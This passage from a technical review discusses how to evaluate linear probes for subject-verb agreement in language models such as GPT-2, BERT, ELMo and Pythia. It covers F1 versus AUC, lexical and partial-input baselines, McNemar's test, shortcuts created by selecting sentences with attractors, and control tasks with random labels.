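A probe can also score lower than the verb-only rule even when its decisions are better than chance. For example, a test set might contain 100 sentences with one verb each, and 50 of those verbs might be errors. A probe might flag only 25 of the verbs, 20 of which are errors.

| | Verb-only rule | Cautious probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs flagged | 100 | 25 |
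| Errors found | 50 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% |

The probe has a lower F1 than the rule, but it classifies 65 verbs correctly (20 errors and 45 correct forms), while guessing would classify about 50 correctly. The rule gives no information about which verbs are wrong.

The reason is that F1 rewards flagging. If a share p of the verbs are errors and a predictor flags a share q at random, its precision will be about p and its recall about q, so that

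F1 = 2pq / (p + q).

The expected F1 from random flagging rises with q, the fraction of verbs flagged. With p = 0.5, flagging a quarter of the verbs at random gives 0.33, and flagging all of them gives 0.67. The verb-only rule therefore has the highest F1 that blind guessing can achieve. For a probe that flags a quarter of the verbs, 0.33 is the fairer comparison, and the cautious probe scores well above that.

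The same problem affects GPT-2's low scores. On layer 11, the probe trained on learner data had an F1 of 0.21, less than half the baseline. A probe that had learned nothing about agreement would get that score by flagging 17% of all verbs at random. So would a probe that had learned something quite reliable, finding only 12% of the errors but never raising a false alarm. Davis and colleagues report F1 without precision and recall, so their results don't distinguish the two cases.

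The area under the ROC curve (AUC) would avoid this problem because it does not depend on how readily the probe flags verbs. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct verb. Guessing and flagging every verb both give an AUC of 0.5.

### Three things called "verb-only"

The phrase "verb-only" fits three different predictors, and a comparison can go wrong if a reader takes one for another.

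| Predictor | Input | Trained? | Can the subject affect the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb-only rule | Which tokens are verbs | No | No |
| Verb-identity baseline | The form of the verb, such as *likes* | Yes | No |
| Probe on the verb's contextual representation | The vector that the model computes for the verb in its sentence | Yes | Yes |

The verb-identity baseline is the stricter lexical control because it can learn which verb forms are often wrong. This helps it little on the balanced templates, as Marvin and Linzen's 5-gram model illustrates. In simple sentences, that model chose the right verb form 79% of the time because its training text contained some of the subject-verb pairs. For the other pairs, it chose the more common verb form, which would be right half the time if used as the only rule.

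A probe on the verb's contextual representation receives only the verb's vector. In that sense it is "verb-only", but it is not a lexical baseline, because the vector can encode the subject's number, and the experiment tests whether it does. Davis and colleagues' probe works this way when it classifies a verb. Someone who used such a probe as the baseline would subtract the effect they wanted to measure.

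### Autoregressive models after GPT-2

Davis and colleagues concluded that GPT-2's vectors do not linearly encode enough information to separate right verb forms from wrong ones. The version they tested has 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. More recent work suggests that the result reflects both the model and how they tested it.

The predictions of GPT-2 and other autoregressive (left-to-right) models depend on the subject's number. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven autoregressive models, including two versions of GPT-2, on sentences such as *The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly was designed*. The adverb before the verb doesn't mark number, so it doesn't help a model choose between *was* and *were*. Surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a word's probability, averaged 5.5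 bits for grammatical verbs and 11.3 bits for ungrammatical ones. A difference of 5.8 bits makes the grammatical form about 56 times as probable as the ungrammatical one.

When the subject was singular and the verb wrongly plural, a plural noun between them still lowered the verb's surprisal by 2.4 bits, making the error about five times as probable. People similarly read the wrong verb faster after such a noun.

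The results for relative clauses were much less consistent. In *The marines who the officer wants to promote*, the noun that might interfere is *marines*, which comes before the subject of *wants*. Grammatical verbs were again less surprising than ungrammatical ones (11.2 bits versus 16.5), but the effect of the other noun varied across models, and no model matched the human pattern. Most sentences in Davis and colleagues' test contain object relative clauses, so a model may usually prefer the right verb form in them without handling the two nouns consistently.

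These behavioural results concern the model's state before it processes the verb, which is when an autoregressive model needs the subject's number. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) locates a direction for number in the vector of the last token before the verb, in three sizes of GPT-2 and in larger models with up to 32 billion parameters. Reflecting the vector across this direction, which swaps singular and plural, made the models choose the wrong verb form. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues also used the last token before the verb when they trained a linear probe for number on Pythia-410M.

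Davis and colleagues' probe used the vector of the verb itself. At that point, a model trained to predict the next word already has the verb as input, and may not need to record whether it was correct. BERT and ELECTRA had to predict or check the word at each position during training, so a mismatch at the verb is more directly relevant to what they learned. Davis and colleagues point out that reading direction alone can't explain the gap between the models, because XLNet did poorly even with access to the words on both sides.

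### Why a linear probe may miss a mismatch

There is also a mathematical obstacle. Write s for the number of the subject and v for the number of the verb, with +1 for plural and −1 for singular. The product sv is +1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. A linear probe that receives s and v as separate features can only compute

as + bv + c,

and this would have to be positive for both correct combinations and negative for both errors. Adding up its values for the two correct combinations, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), gives 2c, so c must be positive. Adding up its values for the two errors, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also gives 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions.

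A linear probe may therefore fail to detect an agreement error even when the vector encodes the number of both the subject and the verb. The probe needs a feature for the mismatch itself, which the model would have to compute. BERT's later layers apparently contain such a feature, or something that correlates with it. GPT-2's low score is evidence against a strong mismatch feature at the verb, but the vector there may still encode both numbers.

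Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, measured how much this limit matters in three Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained 30 linear probes on individual words in ordinary English text. They then applied these probes to a subject and a verb, and trained a second classifier on the resulting 60 scores to decide whether the two agreed. A linear classifier had an AUC of 0.73 to 0.76, while one that multiplied two weighted sums of the scores reached 0.90 to 0.96. The linear classifier still beat chance, presumably because the 60 scores contained more than two clean number features.

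Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences for both agreeing and disagreeing pairs. None of the models processed an actual agreement error, so the experiment does not test whether their vectors encode one. It does confirm that a linear probe can miss much of the information that a slightly richer probe would recover.

### Recent linear probes for errors

Two studies from 2026 trained linear probes on newer autoregressive models to detect ungrammatical sentences. Both used BLiMP, a benchmark of English minimal pairs that covers agreement and many other rules.

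Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, examined 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including the small GPT-2. Their design deals directly with word identity. For each token, they averaged all of its vectors and subtracted the average from each one. After this step, *likes* and *like* have the same average vector, so a probe can no longer profit from one of them being wrong more often. The probe itself is about as simple as a classifier can be. It takes the average vector μ₁ of the grammatical examples and the average μ₀ of the ungrammatical ones, and calls a new vector x grammatical if

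(μ₁ − μ₀) · x > 0.

Li and Kim applied the probe at the critical word, where the error becomes certain (*likes* in *These dogs likes to jump*), and at the word before it. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. Every model, including GPT-2, had successful probes at the critical word but none at the word before. Probes trained on one kind of error often worked on others, which they could not have done by memorising a list of bad verbs.

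This qualifies Davis and colleagues' conclusion about GPT-2 but doesn't overturn it. Five points is a low threshold, and the result covers 40 sets of sentences, only some of which test agreement with a verb. In the five models with the strongest signal, the successful probes had an average accuracy of 66.6% in English. Li and Kim also trained their probes on benchmark sentences, while Davis and colleagues trained theirs on essays or Wikipedia and tested them on templates. Subtracting a word's average vector doesn't remove information about combinations of words, so the probe could still compare a verb with the nearest noun.

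Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, controlled for word lists through their training data. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a linear probe on the vector of each sentence's last token to separate the originals from the damaged copies. This training does not single out any verb form as an error, so the probe could not learn from it which forms are usually wrong.

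The probe nevertheless transferred to agreement. On BLiMP's agreement sentences, its AUC was between 0.76 and 0.86 in six OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with one to nine billion parameters. The probability of the whole sentence, adjusted for length, had an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.64. The same probes identified the better sentence in 88% to 97% of pairs. The difference between the probes' results on single sentences and on pairs supports Davis and colleagues' view that judging a sentence alone is harder than ranking a minimal pair.

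This is the clearest sign that linear probes can detect agreement errors in autoregressive models. But the scores are not comparable with GPT-2's F1 of 0.45, because Wang, Qiu and colleagues' probe gives one score for the entire sentence and does not have to locate the error. It also uses a later token, usually the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. BLiMP's agreement sentences differ from Marvin and Linzen's templates too. Running Davis and colleagues' test on a current model would show how much of the improvement is due to the model.

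Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, found much less. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In GPT-2 and five Gemma and Qwen models, they looked for features that were more active in ungrammatical sentences, then switched them off. If a feature specifically marks errors, removing it should make ungrammatical sentences more probable and not change the probability of grammatical ones.

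For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, removing 15 candidate features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical sentences by 0.23, so the features evidently affected sentences in general. Across 13 kinds of grammatical rule and six models, only one case, in GPT-2, clearly passed all three of Hardy and Padó's tests.

Hardy and Padó's result is compatible with a successful linear probe, because a probe can add up small contributions from hundreds of features that each have other functions. They suggest that the information may be spread over several layers, or that their method failed to isolate the right features. The evidence so far suggests that newer autoregressive models carry a signal for agreement errors that a linear probe can detect, but it does not favour the existence of a feature that only errors activate.

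## Baselines that see only nouns, the last word or context-free vectors

In number prediction, the lexical cues are in the words before the verb, especially the nouns. To measure how much a probe could gain from these cues, researchers train a second predictor on only part of the input and compare its score with the probe's.

### Building a partial-input baseline

The procedure is the same whichever words the predictor may use:

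1. Decide which words those are, for example all the nouns before the verb, or only the last word.
2. Fit the predictor to the same training sentences and labels as the probe.
3. Fix a rule for words that do not occur in the training sentences.
4. Score the predictor on the same test sentences, with the same measure.
5. Compare its answers with the probe's, sentence by sentence.

The last-word baseline is the simplest. For each word that comes just before a verb in the training sentences, a lookup table stores whether a singular or plural verb followed it more often. The counts below are invented.

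| Last word | Singular verb followed | Plural verb followed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cabinet* | 40 | 6 | singular |
| *often* | 15 | 18 | plural |
| *turnips* | 0 | 0 | singular, the more common answer overall |

The last row shows why the third step matters. *Turnips* is plural, but the table has no entry for it, so the baseline falls back on the more common answer. Suppose a table covers 80% of the test sentences and is right on 90% of those, while the fallback is right on 67% of the rest. The total score is then 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.854. A predictor that used the ending *-s* would do better with the same permitted word, so a crude rule for unseen words exaggerates the probe's advantage over the baseline.

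Linzen and colleagues kept a vocabulary of 10,000 words and replaced every rarer word with its part-of-speech tag. The tags distinguish singular from plural nouns, so their networks didn't have to learn the number of a rare noun. This affected 7.1% of the subjects.

If the baseline sees a single word that occurs in the training sentences, a lookup table works as well as any more elaborate predictor. A table would be useless for a sequence of nouns, because most sequences in the test sentences would be new, so the baseline then needs a learner that can generalise. Ideally, this learner should be as powerful as the model it is compared with.

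### Comparing the answers sentence by sentence

An accuracy p measured on n test sentences has a sampling error. The usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Checking whether two such intervals overlap is a poor way to compare a probe with its baseline, because both answered the same sentences and many of those are easy or hard for both. McNemar's test uses only the sentences on which exactly one of them is right. If the probe alone is right on b sentences and the baseline alone on c, the test statistic is

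(b − c)² / (b + c).

If the two predictors are equally accurate, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In both cases of the following invented example, the baseline scores 85% and the probe 87% on 1,000 sentences.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 740 |
| Only the probe right (b) | 30 | 130 |
| Only the baseline right (c) | 10 | 110 |
| Both wrong | 120 | 20 |
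| Test statistic | 10.0 | 1.7 |

The probe's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance in case A but could easily be due to chance in case B, even though the accuracies are the same in both.

The sentences that only the probe gets right are also worth reading. If most of them end in an adverb, as in *The keys to the cabinet often*, the probe may outperform a last-word table without finding the subject, just because its vector includes information about the last noun.

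### Noun-only baselines

Linzen and colleagues trained their noun-only baselines on the same task as their full LSTM, but using only the nouns in each sentence. *The keys to the cabinet* became *keys cabinet*. One version received only common nouns, and the other also received pronouns and proper nouns. The baselines could learn the number of each noun and use the order of the nouns, but had no access to function words or verbs, which show how the nouns are related.

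A small experiment that Linzen and colleagues ran on the full network shows the effect most clearly. They made up 80 sentence openings in two patterns, such as *The toys of the boy* and *The toys that the boy*. The first needs a plural verb to agree with *toys*, and the second needs a singular verb to agree with *boy*, as in *The toys that the boy likes*. Both openings reduce to *toys boy*, so a noun-only predictor must predict the same verb number for both and get one wrong. The two nouns differ in number in half of the 80 openings, so a noun-only predictor can get at most 60 right. The full network got 77 right.

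On the Wikipedia sentences, the error rates were as follows.

| Test sentences | Full network | Common nouns only | All nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.83% | 4.2% | 4.5% |
| Last noun before the verb is an attractor | 6.5% (singular subjects), 5.4% (plural subjects) | 46.4% | 40% |
| Four attractors | 17.6% | at most 84% | at most 84% |

The baselines are only three to four percentage points behind over all sentences, but about 40 points behind on sentences where the last noun is an attractor. These sentences are rare, so they have little effect on the average. Suppose they make up 5% of the test set, and a baseline is wrong on 46% of them and 2% of the others. Its overall error rate is then 0.05 × 46 + 0.95 × 2 = 4.2%. A network that is wrong on 6% of the attractor sentences and 0.56% of the others would have an overall error rate of 0.83%. The 40-point difference on the attractor sentences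 adds only two points to the overall gap.

The two comparisons are closer when measured as ratios. The full network makes about a fifth as many errors as the common-noun baseline overall, and about a seventh or an eighth as many on the hard sentences. A fair report should therefore give the scores themselves, separately for sentences with and without attractors.

Linzen and colleagues' ordinary language model had an error rate of 6.78%, higher than that of either noun-only baseline. The baselines trained on about 121,500 sentences labelled with the verb's number, while the language model only learned to predict the next word, so its higher error rate does not show that it contained less information about agreement than a list of nouns. Such baselines can be compared directly with a probe, which also trains on labels, but not with a behavioural test of a model that has not trained on them.

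Beating a noun-only baseline shows that a predictor uses something besides the nouns, but that something may be a fairly superficial cue. The full network's error rate was 3.2% with one attractor and no relative clause between subject and verb, 9.9% with a relative clause introduced by a word such as *that*, and 25% when the introductory word was missing, as in *The landmarks this article lists here are*. The last two cases have the same structure, so much of the network's advantage depended on function words that mark it explicitly.

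Guessing would be wrong half the time, so a predictor with an error rate of 84% is responding systematically to the nouns. When four singular nouns follow a plural subject, the list of nouns looks singular. Reversing each of the predictor's answers would make it right 84% of the time, which matters when the training data consist only of such sentences.

### A last-word table on sentences with attractors

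Wang and colleagues compared their Pythia-410M probe with a last-word table on Wikipedia sentences that have one to four attractors and a verb other than *is* or *are*. For tokens that did not occur in the training sentences, the table gave the label that was more common overall. It scored 0.847 on the 5,998 test sentences, while always answering "plural" scored 0.669. The probe reached 0.93 after about 1,000 steps of Pythia's training.

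They trained separate probes at 19 points in Pythia's training, from the first step to the last, step 143,000. The probes became more accurate than the table only as the model learned. Their accuracy, minus the score on a control task whose labels depended only on the last token, rose fastest at about step 300. Pythia's own choices between verb forms improved fastest much later, at about step 1,400. The probes could therefore predict the verb's number long before the model became good at choosing the verb form.

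The interval for the table's accuracy is

0.847 ± 1.96 × √(0.847 × 0.153 / 5,998) = 0.847 ± 0.009,

or from about 0.838 to 0.856. Wang and colleagues ran no formal significance tests and did not publish the number of sentences that only one predictor got right, but their figures are enough to put limits on McNemar's statistic. If 0.93 is taken as the score of a single probe, the probe is wrong on about 420 sentences and the table on about 918. The difference, b − c, is therefore 498.

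- If the table is wrong wherever the probe is wrong, then b = 498 and c = 0, and the statistic is 498.
- If they are never wrong on the same sentence, then b = 918 and c = 420, and the statistic is 498² / 1,338 = 185.

Both values are far above 3.84, so chance in the choice of test sentences cannot explain the probe's lead. The calculation is approximate because Wang and colleagues plot the median over 24 layers, each averaged over three training runs, rather than the accuracy of a single probe. The formula also treats the sentences as independent, although many share a last token. Neither problem is likely to matter for a gap of eight points, but both could matter for a gap of one.

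### How a hard test set can create a new shortcut

Researchers select sentences with attractors because the nearest noun in them is misleading. Linzen and colleagues point out that matching the verb to the most recent noun fails in 100% of cases where that noun is an attractor. But the verb can only be singular or plural, so a predictor trained only on such sentences can learn to choose the number that the last noun does not have, which is always correct.

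This would change a lookup table's prediction for *cabinet*. In the invented counts, 40 singular verbs and 6 plural verbs follow *cabinet* in ordinary text. In the 40 singular cases, the subject is either *cabinet* itself or another singular noun, so *cabinet* is not an attractor. Keeping only sentences in which every noun between subject and verb is an attractor removes all 40. The six plural cases remain, so the table now predicts a plural verb after *cabinet*.

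This is probably why the table scores as high as 0.847, but Wang and colleagues do not discuss the possibility or list the table's entries. The inference also depends on how the sentences were chosen. Goldberg, who selected them, writes that all the nouns between the subject and the verb have the opposite number from the subject. Wang and colleagues mention only that each sentence has one to four attractors, which would allow other nouns that match the subject in number.

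The sentence counts fit Goldberg's description better. *Can RNNs trained on harder subject-verb agreement instances still perform well* (Bansal, Bhatt and Agarwal, 2020) used a natural sample of the same Wikipedia corpus, in which about 7% of sentences had at least one attractor. Wang and colleagues kept only 4.5% of the corpus at the corresponding stage. The missing sentences may be those that also had a matching noun.

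If Goldberg's description is accurate, always predicting the opposite of the last noun's number would be right on almost every test sentence, and so would beat the probe's 0.93. The lookup table scores lower because it stores individual tokens, not this rule, and the last token may be an adverb, the end of a longer word, or a noun missing from the training sentences. The table is therefore a valid baseline but not a strong one, and the probe's eight-point lead over it does not show that the probe uses the subject. The vector of *cabinet* almost certainly encodes that *cabinet* is singular, and a linear probe can predict the opposite number by giving that information a negative weight. In *The keys to the cabinet often*, the model may have copied the number of *cabinet* to the vector of *often*, where the probe could use it but the table could not.

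The selection also changes the majority baseline. In Bansal and colleagues' natural sample, 67% of subjects are singular, but the share falls to 45% among sentences with at least one attractor. Most nouns in English text are singular, so a plural subject is more likely than a singular one to have a noun of the opposite number after it. Dropping *is* and *are* probably accounts for the further fall to 33.1% in Goldberg's selection, since *is* is more common than *are*.

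Training only on sentences with attractors affects what a network learns. Bansal and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether sentences were grammatical. They trained one set on the natural sample of 97,842 sentences and another on the same number of sentences, each with at least one attractor. The table gives the LSTM's accuracy.

| Training sentences | No attractor | One | Two | Three |
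|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural sample | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Only sentences with attractors | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

After training only on sentences with attractors, all four types of network scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on sentences without attractors, which should be easier. Networks that had learned to find the subject would not fail in this way. Language models trained to predict the words in the same sentences showed a weaker effect, scoring between 0.83 and 0.90 on sentences without attractors.

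Bansal and colleagues considered whether the networks had learned to disagree with the most recent noun, and rejected this. Over 30% of the nouns between subject and verb in their training sentences matched the subject, so this rule would often have failed, yet the networks did well on sentences with attractors. The rule would also have scored close to zero on sentences with no noun in between, where the networks scored 0.60. They concluded that the networks had learned subtler patterns, but not syntax. Their result does not transfer directly to Wang and colleagues' probe, which adjusts far fewer weights. However, the rule would fit Goldberg's sentences much better than those of Bansal and colleagues.

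Testing the Pythia probe on ordinary sentences without attractors would help show whether it identifies the subject or predicts the opposite of the last noun's number. In the first case, it should do at least as well on these sentences as on the hard ones, and in the second, it should do worse than chance.

A better design avoids the problem by mixing the training sentences. Linzen and colleagues trained their network only on sentences with at least one noun, of either number, between the subject and the verb. Neither copying the last noun's number nor reversing it works on all such sentences. The network's error rate on sentences with one attractor fell from 4.1% to 3.0%, even though it trained on fewer sentences.

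Mixing sentences with and without attractors does not always keep a last-word baseline from succeeding on templates. Studdiford and Misra used equal numbers of sentences with zero, one, two and three attractors, so the last noun agrees with the verb in a quarter of them. But they drew the subjects from a list of 40 nouns and the attractors from another list of 88. If the lists do not overlap, a last-word table trained on such sentences could learn that nouns from the first list agree with the verb and nouns from the second do not, and so be right every time. This doesn't affect Studdiford and Misra's comparison of verb forms, which needs no trained classifier, but anyone who trains a probe on templates should use the same nouns in both positions.

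### Static embeddings and the input layer

Another baseline keeps the probe but replaces the contextual vectors with static embeddings. A probe that receives a single word's static embedding can use only that word's identity.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, made this comparison for several models that were new at the time, including BERT and the bidirectional LSTM model ELMo. For each model, they trained one probe on the contextual representations and another of the same type on the context-free vectors from the lowest layer. The probes were small two-layer networks, which are more flexible than the linear classifiers used in most agreement experiments.

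None of their tasks tested agreement. The closest was naming the grammatical relation between two given words, such as that of a subject to its predicate in *Atmosphere is always fun*. From the context-free vectors of the two words alone, the probe reached an F1 of 0.80 for both ELMo and BERT. With contextual representations, it reached 0.94 for ELMo and 0.95 for BERT. The probe could therefore get most of its score on this seemingly syntactic task from the identity of the two words.

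The choice of static vectors affects the result. ELMo's context-free layer scored 5.4 points higher on average (out of 100) than GloVe, a widely used set of static embeddings. Tenney and colleagues suggest that ELMo benefits from building its vectors from characters, which gives better access to word endings. A lexical baseline for agreement relies on the ending *-s*, so the model's own input layer is a safer comparison than GloVe, which could make the contextual layers look better than they are.

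The input layer's context-free vectors can be a strong baseline. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026), Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3-8B to predict parts of speech such as noun and verb. Accuracy was 0.88 for the input layer, 0.92 for layer 30 and 0.88 for features from a sparse autoencoder on layer 30. Without the input-layer baseline, the autoencoder's score might have looked like evidence that its features captured information specific to a deep layer. The features may still contain more than word identity, but their score alone gives no reason to think so.

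For number prediction, the corresponding baseline is a probe on the static embedding of the last token before the verb, the same word the lookup table receives. In Linzen and colleagues' trained network, the main direction of variation among the word vectors separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly. A linear probe on vectors like these can classify a noun that was absent from its own training sentences, for which the table has no entry. However, the table can store the best answer for each word it contains, while a linear probe has to use the same weights for all words. It makes sense to run both baselines and compare the full probe with the better one.

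Two details can spoil an input-layer baseline:

- **Position.** BERT marks each word with its absolute position in the sentence, as Goldberg notes. If the baseline uses the vectors after this step, it receives the word's position as well as its identity.
- **Word pieces.** Many models split rare words into several tokens. Bondielli and colleagues represent each word by its first piece. For agreement this could remove a plural ending, so the last piece is the better choice.

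Researchers should also check what "layer 0" means in their software. The vectors must come from a point before the first layer that mixes information between words. Otherwise the baseline contains some of the context it is supposed to leave out.

### Random encoders and narrow windows

A randomly initialised encoder has the structure of a language model but has learned nothing from text. Tenney and colleagues made one by keeping ELMo's trained context-free layer and replacing all the weights above it with random matrices. They then trained probes on its output as usual.

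Such a network does not remove context, and a simplified version shows why. Let x₁, x₂, … be the static embeddings of the words, and let the network compute the state at each word as

hₜ = xₜ + R hₜ₋₁,

where R is a fixed random matrix. Written out, this is

hₜ = xₜ + R xₜ₋₁ + R² xₜ₋₂ + …

A linear probe takes the dot product of hₜ with a weight vector w. The current word contributes w · xₜ, and the previous word contributes w · (R xₜ₋₁), which equals (Rᵀw) · xₜ₋₁. In a high-dimensional space, w and Rᵀw can point in almost unrelated directions, so a probe can be trained to ignore the current word and respond to the grammatical number of the previous one. This gives the probe access to nearby words at fixed distances, even though R was never trained, but no mechanism for finding a subject whose distance varies.

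The random version of ELMo did clearly better than the context-free vectors. Over all tasks, ELMo's learned weights accounted for more than 70% of its improvement over those vectors. The structure of the network and the training of the probe accounted for the rest.

Tenney and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit of context came from a word's immediate neighbours. They trained a small network to combine the static embeddings of a word and its neighbours. With one neighbour on each side, the network closed 72% of the average gap between the context-free vectors and full ELMo. With two, it closed 79%, so most of the apparent benefit of context was available from nearby words.

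When the probe had to label the relation between two words, its F1 with full ELMo fell by only 7 points as the distance grew from adjacent words to eight tokens. The narrow windows and the random encoder did well on adjacent words, but their scores dropped quickly as the words moved apart. In most sentences the subject is close to the verb, so a window of two words before the verb will often include it. As with attractors, a probe's advantage on agreement should therefore be measured on sentences where the subject falls outside that window.

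The baselines remove different things, as the table shows for number prediction.

| Baseline | What it withholds | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Noun-only | Function words, verbs, adjectives | Identity, number and order of all nouns |
| Last-word table | Every word but the last | Identity of the last word, if it occurs in the training sentences |
| Static embedding of the last word | Every word but the last | Identity of the last word, and its similarity to other words |
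| Static embeddings in a narrow window | Distant words | Nearby words and their order |
| Random encoder | Everything that the model learned above its input layer | Traces of earlier words, mixed in a fixed way |

The first four baselines measure how well a probe can do with particular words and no context from the model. The random encoder measures how much the model's training contributed, so a probe can beat it and still rely entirely on the last noun.

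Studies that follow a model through its training already include something close to a random encoder. Wang and colleagues first probed Pythia after one training step, when its weights had hardly changed from their random starting values. Their probes outperformed the last-word table only later in training, so the network's structure and the probe's training were not enough to produce the advantage. Pythia had to learn something that made the verb's number easier to predict, but in sentences selected for attractors, this could be the number of the subject or of the noun that follows the subject.

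## Control tasks with random word labels

A control task keeps the full contextual representation but replaces the true labels with random ones, whereas a lexical baseline keeps the true labels and restricts the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from vectors that identify the words. Its accuracy may then reflect what the probe has memorised rather than what the language model has computed.

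### Building a control task

1. List every word type in the corpus. *Dog* and *dogs* are two types, however often each occurs.
2. Draw a random label for each type from the labels of the real task.
3. Relabel the corpus, giving every occurrence of a type the same label regardless of context.
4. Train a new probe of the same kind on the same vectors, with the new labels.
5. Score it on the relabelled test sentences and subtract:

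selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and storing its label. The labels of *dog* and *cat* give no information about the label of *horse*.

Random labels that are more evenly spread than the real ones inflate selectivity, because guessing the most common label works less well on the control task. Hewitt and Liang therefore drew random part-of-speech labels in proportion to their frequency in the corpus. For a fair comparison, the control probe also needs as much training as the real one. *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) gave both the same number of training steps.

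### Equal accuracy, unequal memorising

Hewitt and Liang tried this on part-of-speech tagging, where the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or plural noun. They took the vectors from the first contextual layer of ELMo and compared a linear probe with multilayer probes, which have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units and can therefore combine features in more complicated ways.

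| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, only 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units improved tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and accuracy on the control task, which measures memorising, by 21.6 points. Ten hidden units tagged almost as well as 1,000. Dropout, which was the most popular way to restrain probes, randomly switches off part of the probe during training. It did not help, and the probe with one hidden layer still scored 93.4% on the control task.

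Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. The next table gives the linear probe's results on both contextual layers of ELMo and on an untrained network that received ELMo's context-free vectors.

| Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

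A probe on the second layer is barely more accurate than one on the untrained network, but it has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so the probe must rely more on what ELMo learned from text.

### Which word gets the random label

Number prediction assigns a label to the whole opening of a sentence, unlike part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, point out that control tasks define labels word by word and so do not apply to sentence-level tasks. To use a control task for agreement, researchers have to choose which word determines the random label. For example, random draws might assign "plural" to *cabinet* and *dogs*, and "singular" to *trees*, *key* and *keys*.

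| Opening | Real label | Random label of the last word | Random label of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The key to the cabinet* | singular | plural | singular |
| *The keys to the cabinet* | plural | plural | singular |
| *The dogs near the cabinet* | plural | plural | plural |
| *The dogs near the trees* | plural | singular | plural |

Wang and colleagues tied the label to the last token before the verb, and that token should be easy to identify from the probe's input vector. The control score therefore measures how well the probe can memorise entries such as "*cabinet*: plural".

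Tying the label to the verb suits error detection, where the probe receives the verb's own vector. Each verb form is randomly labelled correct or wrong, and the control score measures how well the probe can memorise which verbs are labelled wrong. In number prediction the verb is not part of the input, so the probe would have to predict the next verb before it could use a memorised label. A low control score would therefore be weak evidence that the probe cannot memorise.

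When the random label is tied to the subject, the probe has to identify the subject from the vector of a later word, which may contain little about the subject's identity. *Spying on your neighbors* (2020) found that BERT and GPT spread information about a word's identity fairly evenly over the sentence, while ELMo kept it mostly at the word itself. Even where the information is available, the probe has to separate the subject from the other nouns. A high control score would therefore require some way of finding the subject. Agreement experiments try to detect exactly this, so subtracting the control score would remove part of the effect. A low score could mean that the later word's vector contains the subject's number but not its identity.

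A control task is also less informative when the vocabulary is small. A linear classifier with 1,024 inputs can fit any assignment of two labels to 1,025 points in general position. Marvin and Linzen's agreement templates have only 13 target verbs, or about 26 present-tense forms. If the occurrences of each form have similar vectors, even a linear probe can memorise all the random labels. Selectivity would then be close to zero or negative, however well the probe did on agreement. Wikipedia sentences are better suited to a control task because their vocabulary is much larger.

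Having only two labels also limits selectivity. In Wang and colleagues' test sentences, 66.9% of the verbs are plural. If the random labels have the same proportions, a control probe can score about 67% without memorising anything, so a probe with 93% accuracy can have a selectivity of at most about 26 points. That figure is not directly comparable with the selectivity of a probe that chooses among 45 tags.

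### Selectivity and the lead over a lexical baseline

Suppose two probes predict the verb's number on the same test sentences, and the control labels depend on the last word. The figures are invented.

| | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Real task | 90% | 90% |
| Control task | 62% | 88% |
| Selectivity | 28 | 2 |
| Last-word baseline | 85% | 85% |
| Lead over the baseline | 5 | 5 |

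The baseline is the same for every probe, because it depends only on the sentences and their true labels. The control task shows that the probe with a hidden layer is much better at memorising. This doesn't prove that it memorised anything in the real task, but its accuracy there is weaker evidence about the language model.

The two comparisons can also point in opposite directions, as in these invented results:

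| | Linear probe, ordinary text | Probe with a hidden layer, balanced templates |
|---|---|---|
| Real task | 92% | 92% |
| Control task | 60% | 95% |
| Selectivity | 32 | −3 |
| Last-word baseline | 92% | 50% |
| Lead over the baseline | 0 | 42 |

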